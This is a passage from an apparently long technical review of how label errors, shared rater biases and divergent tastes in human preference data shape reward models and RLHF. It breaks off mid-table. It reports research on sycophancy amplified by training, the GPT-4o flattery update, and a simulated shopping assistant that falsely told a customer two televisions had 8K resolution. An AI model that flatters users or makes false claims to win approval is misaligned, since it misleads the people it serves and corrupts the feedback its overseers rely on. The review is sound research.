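The studies' results differ partly because of how they measure performance. The 2024 win rate is measured against the starting policy, so a policy that has learned nothing from comparisons scores near 50%. The 2025 test uses a fixed response as the opponent. Its Llama model had already been trained on the preferred responses before it saw any comparisons, and policies at every flip rate kept that benefit. A drop of 4.9 points on Anthropic HH could therefore be a large part of what the comparisons added. The original labels also contain mistakes. If 20% of them were already wrong, randomly flipping 40% of all labels would raise the share of wrong labels to 44%, and the first row of the table would not show a policy trained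 on clean labels.

### Choices that people do not remember making

Flipped labels would matter less if people reliably caught them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether they do by using choice blindness, a method from psychology in which an experimenter secretly swaps what a person has chosen. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For four of the pairs, Wu showed workers the rejected response on the next page, told them they had selected it, and asked why.

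People noticed 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people noticed none. In 21% of cases, the stated reason drew on the swapped-in response. One person had picked a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of a response that called Lucifer a planet. In another 34.5%, the reason matched the response the person had originally picked, so they remembered something about their choice but didn't object to the swap. The remaining reasons were too vague to trace.

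The 91% is not a flip rate, because the swap came after the choice, and in ordinary data collection the original label would already be on record. The page also showed one response without its A or B label, so people had to rely on their memory of an unfamiliar text. The experiment does suggest that asking raters to justify their choices would catch few recording errors, and that many choices rest on weak preferences.

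AI judges also sometimes accept a false record of their own choices. Wu falsely told fifteen language models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. Some of this resistance depended on the models being able to see their own reasons. When the first answer had contained only a choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Plain disagreement had a stronger effect than a false record. When the experimenter described the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider, the median model reversed its choice 91% of the time.

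### Reward models that lose their margin

To see how wrong labels affect a reward model, Wu flipped the labels on 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. He then trained two reward models on the altered data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 comparisons with unchanged labels.

The average gap between the preferred and the rejected response, called the margin, fell by half at a flip rate of 16% for the small model and 33% for the larger one. The flip formula predicts halving at 25% for small gaps and earlier for large ones. Large gaps could therefore explain the small model's result, but the larger model was more robust than predicted. The 33% figure is less certain because it comes from a curve fitted to five flip rates, none between 30% and 50%.

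Accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the model scores the recorded winner higher, changed much less. For the small model it fell by 0.9 points at 10% flips, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%, before dropping 17.4 points to chance level at 50%. The formula explains this pattern, since accuracy depends on which score is higher and not on the size of the gap. Wu treats the stability as a failure of detection, and a developer who checks only accuracy would indeed miss the damage. The stability is also partly reassuring, because if flips only shrink the gaps, the ranking survives and a lower β can make up for the lost margin.

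When 10% of the labels were flipped, the small reward model's preferences were the reverse of those of the model trained on the original labels in 11.3% of test comparisons. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of comparisons went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. With 30% of the labels flipped, 20.4% of preferences were reversed. Such reversals probably occur mostly on pairs with nearly equal scores, and some would occur between any two training runs.

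Accuracy can also fall much faster. In a simpler test in *On Symmetric Losses*, a network learned to prefer larger digits from 10,000 comparisons of handwritten digits. Its accuracy fell from 89.8% without added flips to 66.2% with 30% of labels flipped and 58.3% with 40% flipped. The network was trained on its data a hundred times over, while Wu's reward models were trained on each comparison once. Repetition gives a network more chance to memorise wrong labels, much as it did with wrong reference answers.

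Wu then used the damaged reward models for best-of-n sampling, with up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The reward model trained on the original labels was the gold standard. Choosing among all 64 responses with undamaged scores raised the gold score by 0.335. The gain shrank as more labels were flipped, and at 50% it was about zero, the same as from picking a response at random.

Yet the damaged models' own scores for their picks kept rising as the number of candidates grew, because the highest of 64 scores tends to be higher than the highest of 8, even if the scores are unrelated to quality. A rising learned reward is therefore useless as evidence that training is working. Half of the most damaged model's labels were wrong, so they contained no information about quality, but its scores still had a rank correlation of 0.39 with response length.

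Selecting from a fixed set of candidates is a milder test of a reward model than reinforcement learning, which can search for outputs that exploit the model's flaws. The gold standard was also trained on human labels that contained errors. These results therefore show how much damage the added flips did, but provide little evidence of how good the original reward model was.

### Comparisons with degrees of preference

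Many datasets record which response won and by how much. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained a reward model on a seven-step scale from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Their method learns a score for each response and thresholds that divide the possible score gaps into seven ranges, one for each label.

They corrupted the labels in two ways. One method moved a label one step up or down, with equal probability, and the other replaced it with a label drawn at random from all seven. The table shows the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known winners, averaged over four categories.

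| Labels corrupted | Moved one step | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 |

Moving every label by one step did no measurable harm. A one-step move can turn "slightly better" into a tie, or a tie into a slight preference, but it never reverses a preference, and the average label for each pair stays almost the same. Accuracy was highest when all labels were moved and lowest when three quarters were, so differences of a few points between rows are probably due to chance.

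The direction of each move is random, so this is a mild form of variance, although Afsharrad and colleagues call it a systematic shift and compare it to a rater who consistently over- or underestimates preferences. A constant shift towards, say, the first response would be a different test. The learned thresholds could not have absorbed such a shift either, because the version the researchers tested forces them to be symmetric around zero.

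Replacing labels at random did more harm, but accuracy fell gradually. With half of the labels replaced, it fell by 8.6 points, and on a second benchmark, RM-Bench, it fell by only 2.5 points, from 0.654 to 0.629. Three of the seven possible labels give the wrong winner and one is a tie, so replacing half of the labels weakens the signal about as much as flipping 25% of them. The experiment did not include an ordinary two-way reward model trained on the same corrupted data, so the robustness may not come from the graded labels.

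### Errors concentrated on close comparisons

Human mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly, because people confuse similar outputs more often than very different ones. Wu therefore also trained reward models with the flips chosen by margin. One version reversed the 30% of comparisons with the smallest margins, and another reversed the 30% with the largest.

Reversing the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models. The small model changed its preference on 40% of test comparisons, close to the 44% it reached when half of all labels were flipped at random. Reversing the clearest pairs left most of the signal intact and changed 23% of preferences.

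This result differs from the finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that only the overall rate matters because every label among the closest pairs in Wu's test was wrong. Two of the noise types in the earlier simulations also put most errors on close pairs, but they flipped the label of any given pair at most about half the time. The flip formula applies separately to each kind of comparison, and with ε = 1 the factor 1 − 2ε becomes −1. Training then reverses the preference for those pairs, even though the average flip rate is only 30%.

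The error rate for each kind of pair can't be the whole explanation, because in the milder version every label on the clearest pairs was also wrong. By a simple count of wins, reversing clear pairs should even be worse. Ten outputs ranked by quality form 45 pairs. If raters get only the 17 closest pairs wrong, the best three outputs still win seven comparisons each and the worst three win two each. If they instead get only the 15 most distant pairs wrong, the worst five outputs win five comparisons each and the best five win four each, which puts the worse half above the better half.

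Real preference data rarely compares every output with every other, so a reward model has to learn from different prompts which features make a response better. Two responses with similar scores may differ greatly in ways the model has not yet learned to judge. If the labels for such pairs are consistently wrong, nothing else in the data corrects what the model learns from them. For pairs where one response is clearly better, the model may learn the same features from the remaining correct labels, which may outweigh the wrong ones. This explanation would fit Wu's result, but he did not test it.

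An experiment in robot control illustrates the distinction between similar outputs and similar scores. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) reversed labels either evenly across all pairs of clips, on the pairs with the most similar movements, or on the pairs to which the reward model gave the closest scores. The learner tries to detect and correct wrong labels. The table gives the average return over five runs for a simulated running robot, where higher is better.

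| Where the flips fall | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Most similar movements | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Closest learned scores | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |

At a 40% flip rate, flipping labels on the pairs with the closest learned scores stopped the robot from learning. The learner checks for labels that strongly contradict its reward model, but when the model scores both options in a pair almost equally, neither label contradicts it strongly. Flips on pairs of similar movements did less harm, probably because similar movements earn similar true rewards, so a wrong label introduces little error.

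However, the pattern varied by task. For a two-legged walker at 40% flips, errors on similar movements left a much better policy than evenly spread errors (360 against 120). Errors on the closest scores did about as much harm as evenly spread errors (113). For a four-legged robot, all three policies were poor at the same flip rate. Results also varied widely between runs, so only the largest differences mean much.

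Li and colleagues also used AI models to compare images of a cart balancing a pole. The smallest model was wrong on 46% of comparisons, yet the policy trained on its labels scored −201, far better than the −2,237 from randomly flipping the same share of labels (scores closer to zero are better). Most of its errors were on nearly identical images. But a larger model with only 7% errors produced a worse policy than random flips at that rate, −158 against −22. That comparison rests on a single run, but it suggests that a low overall error rate does not guarantee a good policy.

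Confusion alone cannot produce the worst case in Wu's experiment. A rater who can't tell two responses apart still picks the better response half the time. If raters guessed on the closest 30% of pairs and judged the rest correctly, the overall flip rate would be 15%, and the guessed labels would be wasted but wouldn't train the model towards a wrong preference. Most labels of one kind can be wrong only if raters have some reason to favour the worse response, such as its length or confident tone.

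## Errors that raters share

More data does not remove a shared bias, such as favouring the longer or more confident output, because raters keep repeating the same mistake. If each rater has a 60% chance of picking the worse of two outputs, the worse one wins about 6 of 10 comparisons and about 6,000 of 10,000. Even inconsistent ratings can be skewed in one direction, as in the PluriHarms harm ratings, where the less consistent raters were more lenient.

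Majority voting increases errors when raters share a bias that makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose five raters judge the same pair independently and each has a 60% chance of favouring the wrong output. The wrong output wins if three, four or five of them favour it, which has a probability of 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.68. With 25 raters, the probability rises to 0.85. Voting reduces errors only when each rater is more likely to be right than wrong.

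Majority voting also affects what a reward model learns. If the dataset keeps all five raters' answers, the wrong output wins 60% of comparisons and has a score lead of 0.41 under the Bradley–Terry model. If it keeps only the majority's choice, the wrong output wins 68% of comparisons and its lead grows to 0.77.

### How training enlarges a small lean

Suppose two responses are equally good, but one flatters the user and 55% of raters favour it. The reward model learns a reward gap of log(0.55/0.45) = 0.2. Training with a KL penalty then multiplies the odds of the flattering response by exp(0.2/β). With β = 0.1, this factor is about 7, so a policy that started out producing the two responses equally often ends up producing the flattering one 88% of the time. If the dataset had kept only the majority choice of five raters, the flattering response would have won 59% of the comparisons, and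 its odds after training would be about 43 to 1.

Random label flips that change the recorded share by a similar amount do far less damage. If 70% of raters prefer the better of two responses, reversing a random 10% of the labels lowers the recorded share for that response to 66%, and at β = 0.1 the trained policy still chooses it more than 99% of the time.

A 55% preference for the more flattering response is hard to notice in any single pair, because distinguishing it from an even split by two standard errors takes about 400 comparisons. But a reward model combines evidence from every pair in which one response is more flattering, and an ordinary preference dataset can easily contain enough of these pairs.

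In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive a general rule for such changes. Take any property that an output either has or lacks, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. If a share p of the starting policy's outputs to a prompt have the property, training changes that share by

p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the starting policy's average of exp(reward/β) over outputs with the property, m₀ is the average over outputs without it, and Z is the average over all outputs. In the flattery example, p = 0.5, m₁ = 7.4, m₀ = 1 and Z = 4.2, so the share rises by 0.38, from 50% to 88%. If the starting policy had flattered only 1% of the time, the same reward gap would have raised the share to 7%.

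A property can win most comparisons and still become less common. When optimisation is weak, whether the property spreads depends on its average log-odds of winning over pairs where only one response has it. Suppose a response that agrees with the user's mistake beats each of nine corrections 55% of the time, but beats a tenth, unusually clear correction only 1% of the time. The average log-odds is (9 × 0.2 − 4.6)/10 = −0.28, so weak optimisation makes agreement less common, even though raters favour it in nine of the ten pairs.

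### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter its user when it shouldn't. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that raters encourage it. They used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset by 23 features, then predicted people's choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors, although people also favoured truthful responses. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, close to the lean in the flattery example.

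In a second test, crowdworkers without internet access compared two answers to a user with a misconception. One answer agreed convincingly, and the other corrected the user and explained why. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. They probably couldn't tell which answer was right. A wish for flattery is an unlikely explanation, because they had not written the question and may not have shared the user's belief. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining the judgements of more people, but under majority voting this helps only with misconceptions that most raters recognise.

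When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. During reinforcement learning, however, the policy repeated them more often and gave more biased feedback on users' work. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so human comparisons cannot be its only source.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing responses had a higher average reward on about 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n sampling produced more agreement as n grew, and on the others it produced less, as their account of amplification predicts. The results don't show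 that raters caused the reward gap, because a reward model too weak to identify the right answer could produce the same scores.

More recent evidence suggests that much of the preference for agreement is appropriate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to measure how far responses agreed with users' claims and whether those claims were valid. The last column below leaves out pairs in which both responses agreed equally with the user.

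| Dataset | Chosen response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The researchers call the overall preference weak, but if two responses were otherwise equal, training at β = 0.1 would turn a 59% preference into odds of about 35 to 1. Where the preference occurs matters more than its overall size. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable response led by about 14 points when the user made a valid factual claim, where agreeing is usually right. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment.

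These differences may come from how each dataset was collected. Chatbot Arena records votes from users of an open website, HH-RLHF used crowdworkers who acted as users, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. A reward model that can't distinguish valid claims from invalid ones may also turn appropriate agreement into a bias by rewarding agreement with both.

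### Length and confident style

The preference for long answers is small in some datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that chosen responses are only slightly longer than rejected ones, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly enlarges even a slight preference for length. In comparisons of clinical answers, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) finds that winning responses were systematically longer, and that responses with higher scores on the qualities most important to safety tended to be preferred less.

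Confident wording can hide mistakes from raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make language models answer cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, which shows that tone affects what raters notice. Other crowdworkers' ratings of overall quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68, though this may be because good answers sound more assertive. Training could make the problem worse if the policy learns to write in ways that make raters less accurate.

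Reward models can favour certain features more than the people whose choices they learn from. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each pair of answers, with 100 pairs per feature. On average, people slightly disliked the additions (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model favoured them (+0.36).

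The reward models' training data may explain their preferences. When only one of two responses contained jargon, people chose that response 54.4% of the time, and when only one used a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time. Jargon may have appeared in expert answers that people liked for other reasons. A reward model that learns to reward the jargon itself will also reward it when a policy adds it to a poor answer. Commercial language models used as judges chose the flattering version in about 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people, so replacing human raters with AI judges may increase the preference for flattery.

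Human comparisons can also reduce a bias that a reward model already has. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared an open reward model before and after it was trained on the HH-RLHF dataset. The extra reward for eloquent text fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points, while harmless text went from losing 0.85 points to gaining 2.09.

### What raters believe about the system

Raters may also share a mistaken belief about what the trained system will be able to do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better if the trained car will drive perfectly, but not if it will sometimes swerve. Raters who overestimate how well the car will drive will choose the short road, and training on their choices may teach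 an unreliable car to take it.

The researchers prove a limit on the damage. Suppose a rater's estimate of the long-run value of one action is wrong by δ, compared with the beliefs that would have led to the best trained policy. The resulting policy's expected return is then lower by at most

δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 can cost up to 10, because the policy may face the same choice repeatedly. If the rater misjudges several actions, the largest error sets the limit. The proof assumes noiseless comparisons of single steps and a policy that stores a separate choice for each situation. It therefore doesn't cover neural networks, in which a wrong label for one situation can change behaviour in others.

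A simulation tested the idea on a small grid with a goal and two cliffs. The agent sometimes moved at random, and the simulated raters assumed a rate of random moves that could be right or wrong. The table gives the average return after training.

| Random moves that raters assumed | Actual: 0 | Actual: 10% | Actual: 30% | Actual: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
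| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs gave the best result in three of the four columns. In the fourth, an agent that moved randomly 10% of the time did better when raters assumed it was perfect. Some of the other differences are small, so the simulation supports the general idea more than an exact rule.

To see whether such beliefs affect real choices, Dandekar and colleagues asked people to compare 15 pairs of driving videos. Both cars in each pair drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. After quality checks, 46 people remained in each group, and the analysis used only the answers they gave with extremely high confidence.

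People who had seen the crash made safer choices than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The study did not train a policy on these choices, so it shows only that beliefs can affect labels. But a company that shows all its raters the same unrepresentative demonstration could give them the same mistaken belief. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters typical behaviour from the current policy, including its failures.

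### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update that flattered users, mentioned at the start, added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The update also included fresher data and changed how the model used memory. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

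OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25. On April 27 it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

The proposed cause is plausible but not established. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says each change had looked beneficial on its own. Neither account includes an experiment that retrained the model without the thumbs reward. Restoring the old version removed all the changes at once, so it couldn't show which ones mattered.

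The tests before release had the same weakness as the training, because they also relied on users' approval. OpenAI had given the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, direct comparisons and usage, which all seemed favourable. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will score better on such tests. No test before release specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and later called the launch the wrong decision.

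### Stress as a possible shared cause

Raters' working conditions could also give them a shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress or distressing material makes many raters favour responses that offer immediate comfort and strong validation and delay practical suggestions. This hypothesis is untested. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, with little direct evidence about people who compare AI responses.

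Even a small effect of strain on raters could matter. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the labels come from raters under strain, and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response. The overall share choosing that response then rises by 0.2 × 0.15 = 3 points. For two equally good responses, a change from 50% to 53% produces a reward gap of 0.12. With β = 0.1, the comforting response becomes about 3.3 times as likely as the other.

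Shared conditions can also make raters' judgements correlated, which reduces the information they provide. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and judgements within each group have an intraclass correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the estimate less precise but doesn't change the 3-point lean.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest auditing finished models with 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and requests on the border between emotional support and safety refusal. The auditor would collect at least five responses to each prompt and measure, among other things, how soon validation appears and how much of it there is relative to practical redirection. If the hypothesis is correct, validation will be much stronger on the distressing prompts than on the neutral ones.

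That pattern would be weak evidence about raters, because a developer might deliberately train a model to comfort distressed users and answer factual questions plainly. The proposed pilot compares three training stages of one open model, Tulu 3 8B, and tests only whether the measurements work. A direct test would follow the same raters over time and check whether their choices change as they see more distressing material. Outside researchers can't run this test on existing commercial data because companies keep the necessary records private. To separate the effects of stress from those of changes in the prompts, an employer could also randomly vary breaks or workloads and give every group the same comparisons.

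### Bias or preference?

Some apparent biases may be preferences that a policy ought to learn. OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o as a selectable model when it released GPT-5, months after withdrawing the April update. It restored GPT-4o after some paying users said they preferred its conversational style and warmth (OpenAI, 2026). By January 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but OpenAI had used the feedback to adjust the personality of newer models.

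Removing a supposed bias can do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a test in which two methods for reducing length bias lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer response. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that some recent reward models have overcorrected and penalise length.

Tests that change one feature at a time can separate some biases from preferences. *One Bias After Another* varies the length of answers to school mathematics problems without changing their correctness. If a reward model prefers a long wrong answer to a short right one because of its length, few people would defend that as a preference. Rewritten pairs like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues can show whether people want jargon itself or only the expertise that often accompanies it. For agreement, the useful comparison is between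 valid and invalid claims, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues separate.

Another test is to give raters the information they lacked and ask them again. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* attributes the weight that reward models place on length and agreement largely to raters who lack the knowledge or resources to judge accuracy. If that is right, raters who can check the facts should often change their choices. Those who keep their choices are more likely to be expressing a real preference.

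In some tasks, raters don't know what will happen after the user takes the advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on the choices of a simulated customer who couldn't see the products' features and had to rely on the assistant. A purchase that met the customer's needs had a positive value that depended on its price, and one that didn't had a value of −1. When the customer judged the conversation immediately, training raised satisfaction but pushed the average value of purchases below zero. One assistant falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted.

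Training raised both satisfaction and value when the simulated customer learned the outcome of the purchase before judging. A study with real users also found improvements in both. The customer's original approval was therefore partly a mistake by their own standard, because they wanted a suitable product as well as a pleasant conversation.

Asking users whether a response was biased is a poorer test, because the bias may affect their answers too. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

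Facts and outcomes can't settle every disagreement. One writer who knows their first poem is weak may still want encouragement, while another wants blunt criticism. If both keep their preferences after learning everything relevant, neither has made an error, and a policy that gives everyone the same kind of feedback will disappoint one of them.

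## Raters who want different things

Raters who want different things will keep disagreeing however carefully they judge. An ordinary comparison dataset records only which output the rater chose, so it doesn't show whether a disagreement comes from different preferences or from a mistake.

### How often tastes differ

In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of AI responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. They called a pair diverging if raters favoured different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. That was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who strongly preferred it.

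These counts alone don't show whether raters disagreed because their tastes differ or because some of them made mistakes. If four raters all prefer the same response but each picks the wrong one a fifth of the time, they still split on 59% of pairs. Three of the researchers therefore read 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and labelled the likely causes. The table lists the causes they assigned to at least a tenth of the pairs in either dataset. A pair can have more than one cause.

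| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The shares are rough because the researchers inferred the causes without asking the raters and agreed only moderately with each other (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). But most of the causes are hard to call mistakes. In one example, raters compared a 356-word answer with a 53-word answer to a question about whether to give a gold or a silver necklace.

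Reward models' scores barely reflect such splits. One model trained on HelpSteer2's five-point ratings scored the two responses 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner and 1.34 points apart when they strongly disagreed. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap in scores could identify the strongly diverging pairs. Ordinary reward models ranked a diverging pair as more divisive than an agreed one 40% to 49% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Training on every rater's label instead of the majority's did not help. A policy trained on these scores would learn a preference held by one side almost as strongly as one that all raters share.

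Replacing the raters with an AI judge doesn't solve the problem. The judge picked a winner in 76% of the MultiPref pairs on which raters strongly diverged, and in 73% of the pairs on which they agreed. When people disagreed over whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%.

### Which output wins a mixed vote

A reward model gives each output a single score, so fitting one to raters with different tastes combines their preferences, as an election does. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted scores rank outputs by Borda count, the average share of raters who prefer an output to each of the others. The proof assumes that the trainer has unlimited comparisons, that every pair of outputs appears equally often, and that the model can give each output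 any score.

The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, changing any one score no longer reduces the loss. With the Bradley–Terry loss, this happens when each output's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate. An output's predicted win rate against a given set of opponents rises with its score, so a higher win rate requires a higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

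Suppose 60% of raters rank three outputs in the order A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes.

| Output | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

A beats both B and C head to head, but B has the highest Borda score. B's best-fitting Bradley–Terry score is 0.31 higher than A's. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the trained policy produces B 95% of the time. If C, which no rater ranks first, were left out of the comparisons, A would lead B by 0.41 and the policy would produce A 98% of the time.

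The result also depends on how often C appears. If A and B are equally common among the outputs drawn for comparison, B overtakes A once C makes up more than a fifth of those outputs. A language model can easily write many slight variations of the same weak answer, which has the same effect as showing C more often. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to outputs with many near-duplicates, although someone still has to decide which outputs count as similar.

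B is a reasonable compromise, since four raters in ten put A last and nobody puts B last. Critics of Borda count usually complain that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Developers who use the Bradley–Terry loss adopt this rule without necessarily meaning to, and a routine step in preparing the data can replace it. If they keep only the majority's choice for each pair, the ranking depends on how many head-to-head contests each output wins, and A comes first.

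Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% whose favorite is A claim to prefer C to B, the scores become 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, and A wins. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive, such as following one randomly chosen rater.

Real reward models only approximate Borda count, because they use the same parameters to score every output, so a change that improves one score affects others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple linear reward model can score one output below another even when every rater prefers the first.

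### Strength of preference

A comparison doesn't record how strongly a rater prefers one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers' comparisons. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer answers about topics other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training then makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority but badly hurts students who need the money.

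The loss depends on how people make errors. Suppose 55% of raters gain 1 unit of value if the policy produces A instead of B, and 45% lose 10. On average, A is worse by 0.45 × 10 − 0.55 × 1 = 3.95 units. If nobody makes errors, A wins 55% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, people err more when they care less. Raters with 1 unit at stake then choose A 73% of the time, and raters with 10 at stake almost never do. A wins only 0.55 × 0.73 = 40% of comparisons, so the reward model correctly gives B the higher score.

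Random error here carries information about how strongly raters prefer an output, because some members of the majority pick the "wrong" one when their preference is weak. If a developer asked each rater the same question many times and kept only that rater's most frequent answer, A would win 55% again and training would favour the output with the lower average value.

How consistently a rater chooses an output shows how strongly they prefer it only up to a point, because a rater who already chooses it nearly every time can't show a stronger preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if 70% of raters gain 1 unit from A and 30% lose 10, A wins 51% of comparisons although it is worse by 2.3 units on average. Raters also make errors because they are tired or uninformed, which has little to do with how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank outputs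 by average value from comparisons alone.

Ratings can in principle do better, because a model fitted to them by least squares predicts the average rating. But this average reflects average value only if people use the scale the same way. On a scale from 1 to 5, someone who slightly dislikes an answer and someone it seriously harms may both give it a 1.

### Reward models with a range of scores

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, predicts a range of scores for each output. One version predicts an average μ and a standard deviation s. For a comparison that output 1 won against output 2, its loss is

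−log Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. A large s brings the predicted chance of winning closer to one half, so the model can represent an output that divides raters. A second version, called categorical, gives a probability to each of several fixed scores.

The researchers tested both on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. In one half, raters chose the more helpful response, and in the other, the less harmful one. The models received no information about which instruction applied. In the version with averages and standard deviations, differences between responses explained 89% of the variance in scores after training on the helpfulness data and 77% after training on the harmlessness data. They explained only 53% after training on both together, so the conflict between the two labeling standards was detectable from the model's output.

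They then tested jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. Each test pair contained a safe response and a harmful one, and the jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful response higher. A cautious variant scored each response by the first percentile of its predicted range instead of the average.

| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
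|---|---|---|---|
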